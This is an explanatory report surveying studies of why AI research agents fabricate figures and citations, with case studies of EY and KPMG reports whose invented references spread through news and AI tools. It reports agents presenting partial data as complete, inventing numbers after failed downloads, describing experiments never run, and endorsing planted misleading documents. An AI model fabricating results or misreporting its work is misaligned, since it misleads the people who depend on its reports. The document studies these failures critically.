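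In 2,100 runs with faults, the agents gave the correct answer in 45.6%, reported failure honestly or gave no result in 37.1%, and fabricated in 17.3%. When a tool returned partial data, they fabricated in 38.3% of runs. When the system denied them permission to open a file, they fabricated in 15.3% and failed honestly in 78.1%.

In one run, an agent had to add up a company's revenue. The tool returned half of the rows and reported success. The agent added them and wrote "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00". The true total was $48,750, so the answer was about 34% too low. The agent added correctly and took every number from the tool, so only the words "across all rows" were false. An honest answer would have given 32,000 as the total of the rows received and warned that some might be missing.

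Kaynar and colleagues count a value as fabricated if an agent states it as fact and it is wrong or unsupported, so their rates include figures like this one as well as figures with no basis. If the 32,000 appeared in a consultancy report, it would have a real source, and a reader could find the error only by checking the full data.

The 38.3% fabrication rate probably understates the effect of partial data, because the agent didn't receive incomplete data in all 324 runs. In 17 runs it never made the call that would have triggered the fault, and in another 84 the fault changed nothing, for example because the result had only one row. If all 124 fabrications occurred in the remaining 223 runs, the rate there was about 56%.

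The researchers call the mechanism silent ingestion. The agent accepts faulty data as valid, does not flag a problem or try again, and bases its answer on the data. In 609 runs a tool returned partial or malformed data, and in 554 of them (91%) the agent repeated the call at most once. This is unsurprising, because an agent has little reason to repeat a call that reports success.

Repeated retries of a failing call could also lead an agent to fabricate, but the retry figures give no sign of this. Among runs with lasting faults, agents fabricated in 7.0% of those with three or more retries of the same visibly failing call and in 20.7% of those with at most one retry. However, the two groups faced different faults. Partial and malformed data arrive without a visible failure, so all 648 runs with those faults fall in the low-retry group and raise its fabrication rate, which is about 14% without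 them. The figures are therefore weaker support for silent ingestion than the paper suggests.

A follow-up experiment interrupted the same tool at the same point and varied only what it returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs when they received partial data, 19.8% when they received a valid but empty result, and 16.0% when the tool reported that the data was unavailable. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 25% of runs with partial data and never when the data was reported unavailable. The smallest Llama model fabricated about equally often in these two situations (37% and 33%), so even an explicit message that the data is unavailable may not help a weak model much.

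When the researchers stopped the agents from writing out their reasoning before each action, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6% overall, and from 38% to 52% on partial data. Writing out its reasoning seems to give a model a chance to notice that a result is incomplete. Both research teams reduced fabrication with extra instructions or checks, though partial data remained the hardest case.

The two experiments gave very different results for cut-off data. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave dishonest answers to only 3.5% of the responses that stopped short, while the four agents fabricated in 38.3% of runs with partial data. This is probably because the response in the first experiment ended before the requested value, so the model had nothing to report, while the remaining rows in the second were still enough to produce a plausible total.

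The two experiments also differ on failures that return an error message. Timeouts led to no dishonest answers in the first experiment, but to fabrication in 14.7% of runs in the second. Agents in the second experiment had more chances to go wrong because their tasks were longer and they could look for the answer elsewhere. Two of them also ran on older Llama models. An error message therefore makes an honest report more likely but does not guarantee it.

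### Does the same thing happen in web research?

Neither experiment tested research on the web, but agents often receive partial data there too. A search result shows only a few lines of a page, a journal may show non-subscribers only an article's abstract, and a page reader may cut off a long table after the first rows. In each case the agent gets readable text, usually without an error message. In the organ-repair example, a search result that gives the €14 million without its scope is partial data.

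The claim that web agents treat such fragments as complete is an inference from experiments in which agents often had only one file or database to work with. Web pages are mostly prose, and an agent can compare several of them. Most of the models tested were also small or old by late-2026 standards. The exception, DeepSeek-V4, fabricated least of the four agents but still did so in 27.2% of its runs with partial data.

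Studies of research agents have found reports that do not match what the agents did. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested eight combinations of agent software and model, including Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8, on 100 scientific research tasks, from the first idea to the final report. They warn that an agent may claim a result that its code does not produce, or describe a method that its logs show it never ran. These failures can be invisible in the report, so finding them requires comparing it with the agent's code, logs and data.

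*From FAIR to AWARE* describes a case closer to the tool-failure experiments, in which agents replaced missing climate or weather model output with random numbers after a download failed. They gave the numbers variable names that made them look genuine. In another case, an agent stated that an inland city was "approximately 392 kilometres from the nearest coastline", although its data contained no distances. The figure was roughly right and probably came from the model's training, but a reader could not have told it apart from the numbers that came from the data.

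### Searching for an answer that is not there

*Search Engines Never Say No* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) tested what agents do when the answer to a question is certain to be missing. The study used 557 questions that an agent could have answered from a searchable copy of Wikipedia, and deleted the relevant passages from that copy. The agent could search up to eight times and had instructions to answer "unknown" if it could not answer the question.

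Like most search engines, the tool always returned its best matches, even when none was relevant. A second version instead returned a message saying that it had found no reliable results and that the information might not be there. The table averages the results for the two sets of questions. The rows do not add up to 100% because some runs ended without an answer.

| Agent | Said "unknown" | Wrong answer | Right answer from memory | Said "unknown" after the message |
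|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 82% | 4% | 94% |
| Qwen3-32B | 31% | 62% | 5% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 50% | 12% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2% | 41% | 32% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1% | 51% | 41% | 4% |
| Search-R1 | 0% | 96% | 4% | 1% |

With the ordinary tool, agents copied words from an irrelevant retrieved passage in about 65% of their wrong answers. This is close to silent ingestion, since the agents treated the retrieved text as an answer. The two Qwen models nearly always stopped doing this when the tool reported that it had found nothing.

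The message had little effect on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, the newest and strongest models in the test. They answered from memory and were right surprisingly often. They may be right less often in consultancy work, because the test questions concerned facts in Wikipedia, which probably appeared many times in their training data, while the sales of a small industry may appear in a single document. An answer in a cited report also needs a source, and an agent that has not found one might attach a loosely related page or make up a link, as probably happened with the Synopsys purchase. Chandradevan and colleagues did not test this, because they asked only for short answers without citations.

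Search-R1 is a small model trained specifically to search. In 72% of its wrong answers after the message, its written reasoning described a finding that the tool had never returned. After four searches that returned only the message, it wrote "I found out that the father of Laertes is Polonius". That is true of the Laertes in *Hamlet*, but it did not come from the searches.

Software scored the answers by matching words, so it probably marked some correct answers as wrong. The shares of wrong answers are therefore upper limits. Such errors would not affect how rarely the Claude 5.5 models said "unknown".

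*HopRefusalBench* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2026) includes 889 questions that nobody could answer as asked, whereas tests that delete passages use questions whose answers exist elsewhere. Some of the 889 depended on a fact that nobody knows, some contained a false assumption, and others left out necessary details. Each question required two to five steps of reasoning, and the flaw could be in any of them. The ten models tested, most from 2026, could search a copy of Wikipedia up to eight times and received no instructions about declining to answer.

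Qwen3.5-397B did best, declining for the right reason in 42.9% of cases, compared with 26.8% for Claude Sonnet 5 and 25.2% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 answered 72.7% of the questions as if nothing were wrong with them. On questions about unknown facts, which are the closest to a request for a figure that nobody has published, the ten models declined correctly in only 11% to 27% of cases. They did better on questions based on false assumptions, perhaps because a search can turn up a page that contradicts a false statement but seldom one stating that nobody knows the answer.

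When the models declined, they gave the right reason at least 84.7% of the time, so their main difficulty was declining in the first place.

Xie and colleagues also ran every question without search. When the models could search, 20% to 67% of their correct refusals turned into other outcomes, while only 4% to 17% of the other cases became correct refusals. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's correct refusals fell from 31.6% to 17.0%, but its false answers also fell, from 64.2% to 35.1%, so search did not simply make it invent more. In 47.0% of cases it used up its eight searches and wrote no answer. A commercial agent has to deliver something at that point, and the experiment does not show whether it would report the failure honestly or invent an answer.

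The researchers switched off the models' extended reasoning, which may have made the results worse. They also checked a sample of the questions and found that about 10% did not meet their quality criteria. These problems make small differences between models unreliable, but they are unlikely to explain why even the best model declined correctly less than half the time.

Both tests used fixed copies of Wikipedia and required only short answers. A direct test of deep research agents would have them search the live web and write full, cited reports, with some requests for figures that nobody has published. The testers would count the reports in which the agent admitted the gap, substituted a related figure and said so, or presented an invented or unsuitable figure as the answer. None of the studies above did this, so it is still unknown how often commercial agents invent a figure after an unsuccessful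 search.

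## Why does searching in many steps not prevent invention?

More searching can accompany worse citations, as Onweller and colleagues found when they raised the limit on tool calls. Researchers have proposed several reasons why agents that search still invent material: tests that reward guessing, graders that ignore references, notes that lose their sources, search software that matches topics, and systems in which nothing checks the claims. All of these could contribute to the same false footnote. Experiments support parts of these explanations, but nobody seems to have changed one factor at a time in a full research agent and counted the invented sources, so the factors' relative importance is unknown.

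### Most tests reward guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, compare a language model to a student in an exam. Most tests of AI models give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being right. On average, a guess earns

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2 points

and abstaining earns nothing. A guess wins whenever the chance of being right is above zero, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits what it doesn't know. The result changes if a wrong answer costs a point:

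0.2 × 1 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.6 points

Now the model does better to abstain.

More generally, if p is the chance of being right and L is the penalty for an error, a guess earns p − (1 − p) × L on average. This is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). A tester who wants a model to answer only when it is more than t confident should therefore set the penalty at

L = t / (1 − t)

A threshold of 50% requires a penalty of 1, 75% requires 3 (the paper misprints this as 2), and 90% requires 9. Kalai and colleagues want testers to state the penalty in the question so that a model can adjust its caution to the stakes.

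"Why Language Models Hallucinate" checked ten popular tests and found that nine mark answers only as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades on a scale, but "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer with some made-up details.

Rare facts give a model many occasions to guess. Kalai and colleagues prove, for a simplified setting, that a model that has only learned to continue text will get facts wrong at a rate roughly equal to or above the share of facts that appeared just once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appeared once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The sales of Belgian organ builders, published in a single annual report, are a fact of this kind. Later training could teach the model to abstain on such questions, but a developer who wants high test scores has a reason not to train it that way.

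OpenAI's web article *Why language models hallucinate* gives results for two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last two columns of the table below add to these results the scores per 100 questions under different penalties.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer | Score without penalty | Score with a penalty of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 |
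| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 |

The older o4-mini ranks higher on accuracy alone, although it made almost three times as many errors. A penalty of only 0.05 points per error would reverse the ranking.

A developer who judges models by accuracy may also reject a fix that reduces wrong answers. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) put 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. Each model answered twice, judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they didn't. All four models gave fewer wrong answers this way, but also fewer right ones, because a correct first answer was lost whenever the second one differed.

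The argument also applies to models with search. Kalai and colleagues point out that right-or-wrong scoring still rewards a guess when a search fails to produce a confident answer. This may be why Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 hardly ever answered "unknown" in the test by Chandradevan and colleagues, even though their instructions allowed it. But the mathematics shows only how a model would maximise its score, not that training has taught commercial agents to do so. A direct test would train two copies of a model, one with penalties for errors and one without, and compare how often they invent material in their reports. If the rates were equal, scoring would not be the cause.

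Some researchers have tried to change the rewards. *I-CALM* (2026) lists earlier methods that either give a model an explicit option to abstain or reward it for abstaining during training. Its own method leaves the model unchanged and states the rewards and penalties in the prompt. These studies mostly concern questions with short, checkable answers, so they don't show whether an agent would also leave a gap in a long report.

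Wrong answers can have causes other than guessing. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a model may confidently repeat a common misconception, and that a test may mark a valid answer as wrong because its answer key lacks that wording. An agent may also garble a web address while copying it, and a penalty for guessing might do little to prevent this.

Evidence from inside models suggests that ignorance is only part of the problem. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied ten small open models just before they produced the first word of a response. For each question, the researchers took the model's score for the most likely word to begin an answer and subtracted its score for the most likely word to begin an abstention, such as "I don't know". When they compared an answerable question with an unanswerable one, the difference was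 larger for the answerable question about 81% of the time. Yet the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

Nguyen and colleagues showed that models can hold information that a question is unanswerable and answer it anyway. They traced this to a small set of components. Those that favoured answering acted early in the model's calculation, while those that favoured abstaining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the result. In one of the three tests, the researchers had removed a document needed to answer each question, much as a search might miss it. The findings are consistent with the argument that scoring encourages models to guess, but they don't establish that scoring caused this behaviour.

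A long report is harder to score than an exam answer. Kalai and colleagues count a long response as wrong if it contains at least one falsehood, though they concede that it would be natural to consider degrees of error. Under this rule, a report with one invented figure gets the same score as a report with eleven. To discourage further inventions, penalties would have to apply to each false claim, which requires a grader that can check claims.

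### What the graders of reports measure

Rao and colleagues counted invented links in reports from *DeepResearch Bench*, a test that grades a report's quality separately from its citations. An AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, assigns the quality score, called RACE.

The judge first reads the task and sets weights for four qualities: comprehensiveness, insight, following instructions and readability. For a sample task about investing in chargers for electric vehicles, the weights are 0.30, 0.35, 0.20 and 0.15. The judge then writes specific criteria for each quality and grades the report from 0 to 10 on each criterion, next to a reference report on the same task. Google's deep research agent wrote the reference reports. The weighted grades produce the final score:

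quality score = 100 × report's grade ÷ (report's grade + reference's grade)

A score of 50 therefore means that the report is as good as the reference.

Before the judge grades a report, a model strips out every link, citation mark, footnote and reference list, because complicated citations can interfere with the grading. Two reports with the same text should therefore get about the same quality score, even if the sources in one are invented.

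This scoring could favour invention when a request can't be answered. Suppose the task is the organ-repair report, the weights are those of the sample task, and the reference report gets 7 for every quality. The other grades here are also hypothetical. One report says that nobody has published the market size for 2025. The judge gives it 6 for comprehensiveness, 6 for insight, 5 for following instructions and 8 for readability, for a weighted average of 6.1 and a final score of 46.6. Another report contains an invented figure and a forecast based on it. It gets 8, 7, 8 and 8, for an average of 7.65 and a final score of 52.2. A real judge might reward candour or recognise a false number, but it would have to do so without seeing a source.

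The second part of *DeepResearch Bench*, called FACT, checks citations. Software fetches each cited page, and another AI judge decides whether the page supports the statement. Of the 16 systems tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search had the highest percentage of supported citations (94%) and the lowest quality score (28.5). Google's agent had the highest quality score (48.9) and the most supported citations, an average of 111 per report, with 81% of its citations supported.

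The same two systems were also at opposite ends of the ranking by Rao and colleagues, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest share of invented links and Google's agent the highest. Higher quality did not always come with more invented links, however. OpenAI's agent was second on quality and had the third-lowest share of invented links. Across the ten systems in both studies, the correlation between the two rankings is only about 0.18 (1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship), so a high quality score is a poor guide to whether a report's links are real.

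Human graders may have the same blind spot. To test the AI judge, the researchers had more than 70 specialists grade reports on the same four qualities. The specialists spent 225 hours on 600 gradings, about 22 minutes per report, which is too little time to read a long report and open 100 links. The AI judge agreed with their preferences in 71% of comparisons between two reports, slightly more often than the specialists agreed with one another (68%). RACE may therefore imitate well how an expert judges a report on a first reading.

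Developers compete on RACE scores; *Deep Researcher with Sequential Plan Reflection and Candidates Crossover* (2026), for example, uses them to compare its new research agent with rivals. Using a checklist doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, specialists wrote 419 checklist items for the 100 tasks. Kimi K2, which wrote the probably invented investment return, met 66.6% of the items, more than Google's agent (63.0%), and came second on the quality score. Yet its reports had about three times as many writing failures as Google's.

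RACE's published scoring rules take no account of references, but no one has tested whether this affects fabrication. RACE can't have caused the invented links in the original reports, because the agents wrote those reports in April and May 2025 and the benchmark appeared in June. Developers may have used similar graders earlier, but they rarely disclose what they train their agents on. This explanation would be much weaker if later agents fabricated just as much after a reference check was added to the quality score.

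### How a citation gets separated from its evidence

An agent that reads 100 pages has to shorten its notes. The notes mainly help it decide what to do next, such as which searches it need not repeat. Rasheed and colleagues point out that notes can serve this purpose without recording which source supports which claim. The summary "market of about €14 million, no newer figures found" is enough for the agent to stop searching, but it can't support a footnote because it doesn't name the source of the figure.

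If the address has dropped out of the notes, the model can only write one the way it writes a reference from memory, token by token. Small errors add up quickly. If an address consists of 25 tokens and the model gets each one right with a probability of 99.5%, independently of the others, the chance that the whole address is right is

0.995²⁵ ≈ 0.88

and about one link in eight will be wrong. The 99.5% is an assumption, but the calculation shows why a model that is nearly always right about each token can still produce many dead links.

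Another design would prevent invented links. The software keeps a numbered list of the pages the agent has opened, and the model cites a page by writing only its number. The software then inserts the address and rejects any number that isn't on the list, so the agent can't cite a page it never opened. It can still choose the wrong number or cite a page that doesn't contain the claim.

Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's agent invented fewer links than Google's because it may cite only pages it has visited, but they couldn't inspect either product. The dead links offer some indirect support, since about 65% of those from OpenAI's agent had archived copies, compared with 28% for Google's. The researchers take a high share of once-working links as a sign that an agent retrieved its addresses rather than inventing them, perhaps from an outdated search index.

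Their explanation, that agents invent links by blending parts of several retrieved addresses, is a hypothesis. An agent could also have miscopied a single address or written one from memory. The agent's logs could help distinguish these possibilities. A blended address would combine recognisable parts of two or more retrieved addresses, a miscopied one would differ from a single retrieved address by a few characters, and one written from memory might resemble none of them.

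*DeepResearch Bench* took the search-augmented models' citations from the data that each company supplies with an answer, then added the numbered markers itself. Some of these web addresses may therefore have come straight from the search software rather than from the model. If so, some of the links that Rao and colleagues counted as invented could have pointed to real pages that no archive had saved.

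The best evidence that agents lose track of sources comes from records of their work, such as the identifiers in *From FAIR to AWARE* that had never appeared in the agent's search results. These records don't show what share of invented links this problem causes. Researchers could test that by running the same agent twice, once with addresses attached to every note and once without. If the number of invented links stayed the same, lost addresses would not be the main cause.

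### Why a page on the right topic may not support the claim

An agent can keep every address and still cite a page that doesn't support its sentence. Rasheed and colleagues trace this to the way retrieval software finds pages. The software turns each text into a list of numbers, called a vector, and ranks the pages by how closely their vectors point in the same direction as the vector of the query. The usual measure is the cosine:

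cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

A simple version uses word counts as the vector. Take the claim "organ repair costs doubled after 2010". The sentence "organ repair costs fell after 2010" shares five of its six words with the claim, so the cosine is 5/6, or 0.83. The sentence "since 2010 craftsmen have charged twice as much" supports the claim much better, but it shares only the year, so the cosine is 0.14.

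Modern software uses vectors learned from large amounts of text, in which "twice as much" is close to "doubled", so it would rank the supporting sentence much higher than a word count does. But a sentence that contradicts the claim may also rank near the top, because it is on the same subject and uses similar terms. In a medical example from Rasheed and colleagues, a search for evidence that a treatment reduces a symptom will find papers that mention both, including papers that found no benefit. They also describe chemistry agents that planned correct syntheses but credited the reaction conditions to papers that had used different catalysts or starting materials.

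If this explanation is right, most unsupported citations should lead to relevant pages. Onweller and colleagues found this pattern in every model they tested. But the same pattern would appear if the search had found a suitable page and the model had then exaggerated its content, so the figures don't show that retrieval is the cause.

Rasheed and colleagues make this argument in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, a perspective paper with no experiment on the question. Public search engines also use signals other than similarity, and an agent can read a page and reject it. A good reader would notice the word "fell" in a passage about costs. To measure the effect of retrieval, a researcher could keep the same writing model and replace the search results with pages that people had checked for support. If the model still made as many unsupported claims, the problem would be in the reading or writing.

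### When nothing in the system checks the claims

In a consultancy, a partner can refuse to sign a report until somebody produces the evidence. Many agents have no equivalent step and stop once they have produced a report. Rasheed and colleagues argue that developers often reward agents for completing the task, and that the agents then fail to disclose when the evidence contradicts the goal.

One example comes from an outside evaluation of The AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana that runs experiments and writes papers about them. The system was asked to reduce the computation needed to train a neural network without losing accuracy. Its new method was more accurate but used more computation, so it had failed. The paper still claimed improved training efficiency and gave the accuracy as its main evidence. In another case, the plan called for an experiment with several settings.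 Later changes to the code left only one, but the paper still described them all. Both papers followed their original plan more closely than their results.

A market report can go wrong in the same way. If the outline has a table with a cell for 2025 sales, the writer has to put something there. This fits what Yu and colleagues observed in reports with a demanding structure. It also fits the effect of CrewAI's instructions in the experiment by Sethi and colleagues, although that experiment didn't vary the format of a report.

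*How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* and *DeepResearch Bench* used the same method to measure how many citations the cited pages supported. Their results are only roughly comparable, because the first paper's tasks specify more about length, scope and presentation than the original *DeepResearch Bench* tasks.

| Agent | Original tasks | More prescriptive tasks |
|---|---|---|
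| Google | 81.4% | 57.1% |
| OpenAI | 78.0% | 66.0% |
| Perplexity | 90.2% | 5.3% |

All three agents did worse on the more prescriptive tasks, as one would expect if a strict format encouraged invention. But the teams ran the tests months apart, and the products may have changed in between. The longer tasks were also harder in other ways. Perplexity's result is hard to believe, because the same test found an average of about 29 supported citations per report, which at 5.3% accuracy would ordinarily require more than 500 citations. The stricter format also did not always reduce the evidence. Supported citations per report fell from 111 to 48 for Google's agent but rose from 41 to 77 for OpenAI's.

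A better test would give the same agent the same question in two formats, one with an empty cell for the 2025 figure and one that also offers "not published" as a valid entry. If the agent invented a figure equally often in both, the format would not matter. The idea that nothing checks the claims is also too broad, because Rasheed and colleagues themselves mention that OpenAI uses additional models to grade and review its agent's work. Such models help most if they can open the cited pages.

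### Doesn't searching reduce fabrication?

Searching does prevent some invention. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which models made fewer false statements when they could retrieve documents, and the medical study by Wu and colleagues found a similar benefit for links. Any explanation of why agents still invent must also account for these gains.

The two findings are compatible, because search affects how often an agent lacks an answer more than how it behaves when it lacks one. The share of invented statements can be written as a product:

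invented share = share the agent has no evidence for × share of those it fills with an invention

Suppose a chatbot without search lacks evidence for 60% of its statements and invents half of those, so 30% of its statements are inventions. If search reduces the share lacking evidence to 10% and the chatbot still invents half of those, 5% of its statements are inventions. Search has then removed five sixths of the inventions without making the chatbot any more likely to say when it lacks evidence.

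Search may even make a model less likely to decline to answer, since many correct refusals in the test by Xie and colleagues disappeared once the models could search. Search can also return an irrelevant passage, from which the model may copy a wrong answer. The pages it finds may themselves contain invented material, which the model can repeat with an accurate citation.

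## What happens when the web itself contains invented material?

An agent can accurately copy a figure from a real page, cite the right address, and still pass on something that another AI system made up. Because the link opens and the page supports the sentence, the checks that Onweller and colleagues ran would have counted the citation as correct. Edward Tian of GPTZero calls such errors "secondary hallucinations", according to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies in a report designed to sell clients*. He warns that reports from large consultancies spread them because people and AI systems consider these reports credible and reuse them.

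### How a $200 billion figure changed its meaning

*Points of Attack* (2025), EY Canada's withdrawn study of loyalty fraud, estimates on page 10 that the world's unredeemed loyalty points are worth over $200 billion. Its list of resources credits this estimate to a McKinsey report that does not exist. The entry gives the address of McKinsey's home page, which works, so a check for broken links would not have caught the false citation.

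The number is older than EY's study. GPTZero found the phrase "$200 billion loyalty economy" in a Forbes article from 2020. In Fintech Nexus' *Loyalty points set to transform fintech in 2022*, an interviewee said that 200 billion points were awarded each year and half were never redeemed. At one cent each, those points would be worth $2 billion. *The Tokenized Future of Rewards* (2025), by the blockchain company Chain, gives another version.

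Regen, Handa and Galletto of EY changed the claim again in *Reinforce loyalty program safeguards*, a web article promoting the study. They wrote of $200 billion in unredeemed value "with 30-50% of these points going unused". This combines the study's two contradictory statements and makes little sense, since unredeemed points are by definition unused.

| Publication | What the 200 billion stands for |
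|---|---|
| Forbes, 2020 | Dollars in the "loyalty economy" |
| Fintech Nexus, about 2022 | Points awarded each year, half of them never redeemed |
| Financial IT, before EY's study | Dollars' worth of points that "sit idle each year" |
| Chain, August 2025 | Dollars' worth of points issued each year, with about $50 billion unredeemed |
| EY, page 4 | Dollar value of all points, 30–50% of them unused |
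| EY, page 10 | Dollar value of the unredeemed points alone |
| Regen and colleagues | Dollar value of unredeemed points, 30–50% of them "unused" |

EY probably copied the false McKinsey reference from the Financial IT blog post, which also mentions the idle $200 billion in nearly the same words as EY's study. The last five entries in EY's list, starting with McKinsey, are formatted differently from the rest, so somebody may have copied them together from another source.

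Both writers may instead have got the reference from the same AI model. This is less likely, because the models that Topaz and colleagues tested hardly ever produced the same false reference that an earlier author had published. The dates do not show which explanation is right. GPTZero says the blog post appeared six months before EY's study, which was published in December 2025 but is dated 14 July. If GPTZero counted back from December, the post appeared only weeks before EY's text was finished.

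Nobody has established who first made up the McKinsey report, or whether they used AI. The figure may be an old estimate that people garbled as they repeated it. In that case, AI may have contributed only the reference, which made a vague number look like the result of research.

### Did 60 newspapers repeat EY's inventions?

GPTZero wrote that a Canberra Times article mentioning EY's study was syndicated to more than 60 Australian newspapers. *Don't click that link* (Mascarenhas, 2026) is about text messages that try to trick customers of the airline Qantas. Its two sentences on EY's study say that criminals treat loyalty points as a "shadow currency" and that thieves can drain an account for weeks or months before anyone notices. The article doesn't include the $200 billion figure or any of the false references.

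The article was syndicated. The Oberon Review, a regional paper in New South Wales, carried the same text, and a third paper, The Leader, seems to have done so too. But GPTZero did not publish a list of the 60, and no other source confirms the number. Even if the number is right, the websites all carried one journalist's article, so 60 newsrooms did not each choose to trust EY. The number is therefore poor evidence that EY's fabrications reached many people.

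The article has its own sourcing problem. Mascarenhas quoted "shadow currency" as EY's term, but the phrase does not appear in EY's study. It may come from other EY material, such as a press release.

A day later, Aviation A2Z (2026) retold the story and credited The Leader. It dropped EY's name and attributed the claim about a shadow currency to "a recent industry report". A reader who later heard that EY had withdrawn its study would have no way of connecting the withdrawal to this claim.

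Mascarenhas's article still carried no correction or note on 17 June 2026, about four weeks after EY took the study down. The article contained no invented figure to remove. But EY had told Information Age that it was reviewing how it came to publish the study, and the article did not mention the review.

### What did trade sites and AI tools repeat?

A statistic from KPMG's withdrawn report on AI agents spread beyond the report. KPMG wrote that 55% of chief executives ranked AI as "their top investment priority" and gave the source only as "KPMG research". GPTZero compared this with KPMG's annual survey of chief executives, published the same month, in which 71% called AI "a top investment priority". The 2024 figure was 64%, so the 55% matches neither year.

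This does not prove that the 55% was invented. Fewer people will call something *their* top priority than *a* top priority, so the lower number could come from a different question. Until KPMG identifies the research, the claim is unsupported, which is a lesser fault than fabrication.

According to GPTZero, the trade publications CXM, CX Dive and Mi3 and a major Czech newspaper covered KPMG's report, and claims from it, including the 55% figure, reappeared in such coverage. GPTZero does not specify which outlet used which claim, or whether any issued a correction. The outlets had about eight months to repeat the claims, because KPMG removed the report only after the *Financial Times* wrote about the errors in June 2026, as Going Concern reported.

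GPTZero also published screenshots of AI tools drawing on the two reports. ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity all used EY's study to answer "What is the average time to detect loyalty fraud?" EY had given no source for its statement that "the average time to detect loyalty fraud ranges from 150 to 180 days".

These screenshots show that such answers occur, but they are weak evidence of how often. The question repeats EY's sentence almost word for word, and search software favours pages that resemble the query. A user who asked about stolen air miles might have got other sources. GPTZero counts the detection time among EY's hallucinations but has shown only that EY gave no source for it.

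Coverage of the withdrawals introduced new errors. Consulting.ca misreported the false McKinsey figure as $200 *million*. Information Age reported that nearly three quarters of the references in EY's study were hallucinated, but the count was 16 of 27, or 59%. It may have also counted the four references that GPTZero considered doubtful.

Web pages can also present an inference as fact. KPMG has not confirmed that AI produced its false citations, but the summary in OECD's *KPMG AI Report Plagued by AI-Generated False Citations and Case Studies* (2026) states that AI generated them. A label beneath the summary discloses that AI wrote it. An agent looking for a reputable source on the case could cite this page accurately and still overstate the evidence.

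### An experiment with misleading documents

Outsiders see only an agent's answers, so the cases do not show how an agent behaves when it comes across a false claim. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this by adding misleading documents to the material agents could find, while keeping those documents off the public web.

The researchers chose one false conclusion for each of the 100 tasks in *DeepResearch Bench* and prepared 5,933 documents supporting these conclusions. People checked every conclusion against authoritative sources to make sure it was false. Two open agent frameworks, DeerFlow and WebThinker, then did the tasks, each with three models: DeepSeek-V4 Pro, Qwen3.5-397B and Intern-S1-Pro.

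An AI judge counted a report as a failure only if the report endorsed the false conclusion, not if it only mentioned or rejected it. The judge agreed with human reviewers on 99.7% of a sample of 300 reports, so its verdicts are more reliable than those in most tests of citations.

Without misleading documents, none of the six combinations of framework and model reached a false conclusion. With one misleading document, an average of 54.7% of the reports endorsed a false conclusion. Adding more documents made little difference, as the rate peaked at 61.0% with three and was 58.3% with five. It also hardly mattered whether the documents were at the top or the bottom of the search results.

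Timing mattered much more.

| When the documents entered the agent's work | Reports endorsing the false conclusion |
|---|---|
| Before the research began | 40.5% |
| During the research | 44.2% |
| Just before the agent wrote the report | 85.5% |

The 85.5% is an average of combinations that ranged from 77% to 94%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that an agent with more research ahead of it has more chances to drop a false claim or find evidence against it. An agent that runs one last search to fill a gap in its draft may resemble the agents in the last row, though the experiment did not test that.

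Agents were also more likely to accept a document if it looked like an academic paper rather than a social media post, and they trusted prestigious institutions more than obscure ones. This is generally sensible, but it means they are more likely to believe an invented figure from a minor blog once a Big Four firm repeats it in a report.

Gemini Deep Research, the only commercial product in the test, endorsed the false conclusion in 27% of its reports when given one misleading document and 54% when given three. When the documents came from low-authority sources, the rate was 8%. The researchers could not alter Google's search results, so they supplied the documents through the product's feature for local sources. An agent may give more weight to material from its user than to pages it finds on the web, so these rates may not apply to ordinary searches. The study did not include agents from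 OpenAI or Anthropic.

The models could recognise the documents as misleading. Before the main test, five models with web search checked each document, and the researchers kept only those that all five identified as false. The five included all three models that later ran the agents, so a model could reject a document when asked to check it, then accept the same document while researching a report. DeerFlow passes the documents it retrieves to the part that writes the report, without requiring the model to check whether they are true.

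Zhu and colleagues tried two defences on DeerFlow. One was an instruction to treat retrieved information as unverified until a primary source or independent evidence confirmed it. The other was a second agent that checked the finished report claim by claim.

| Defence | Reports endorsing the false conclusion, by model |
|---|---|
| None | 60–76% |
| Instruction to verify | 37–57% |
| Second agent | 20–58% |
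| Both | 15–62% |

Both defences helped every model, but even in the best result, about one report in seven reached a false conclusion. For Intern-S1-Pro, combining the defences worked slightly worse than using either alone. The second agent searched the same mixture of sound and misleading documents as the first, so it could find the false claim again and take it as confirmation. The same could happen to a person who searches for the $200 billion figure to check it and finds EY's web article.

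### Why the rates do not carry over to accidental errors

The experiment tested the effect of planting a document that argues for a false answer to the question the agent is researching. An accidental error is usually a detail in a text about something else, such as one wrong number in a 44-page study. The agent may never find the error, or may find it and not use it, so accidental errors should end up in far fewer than 54.7% of reports.

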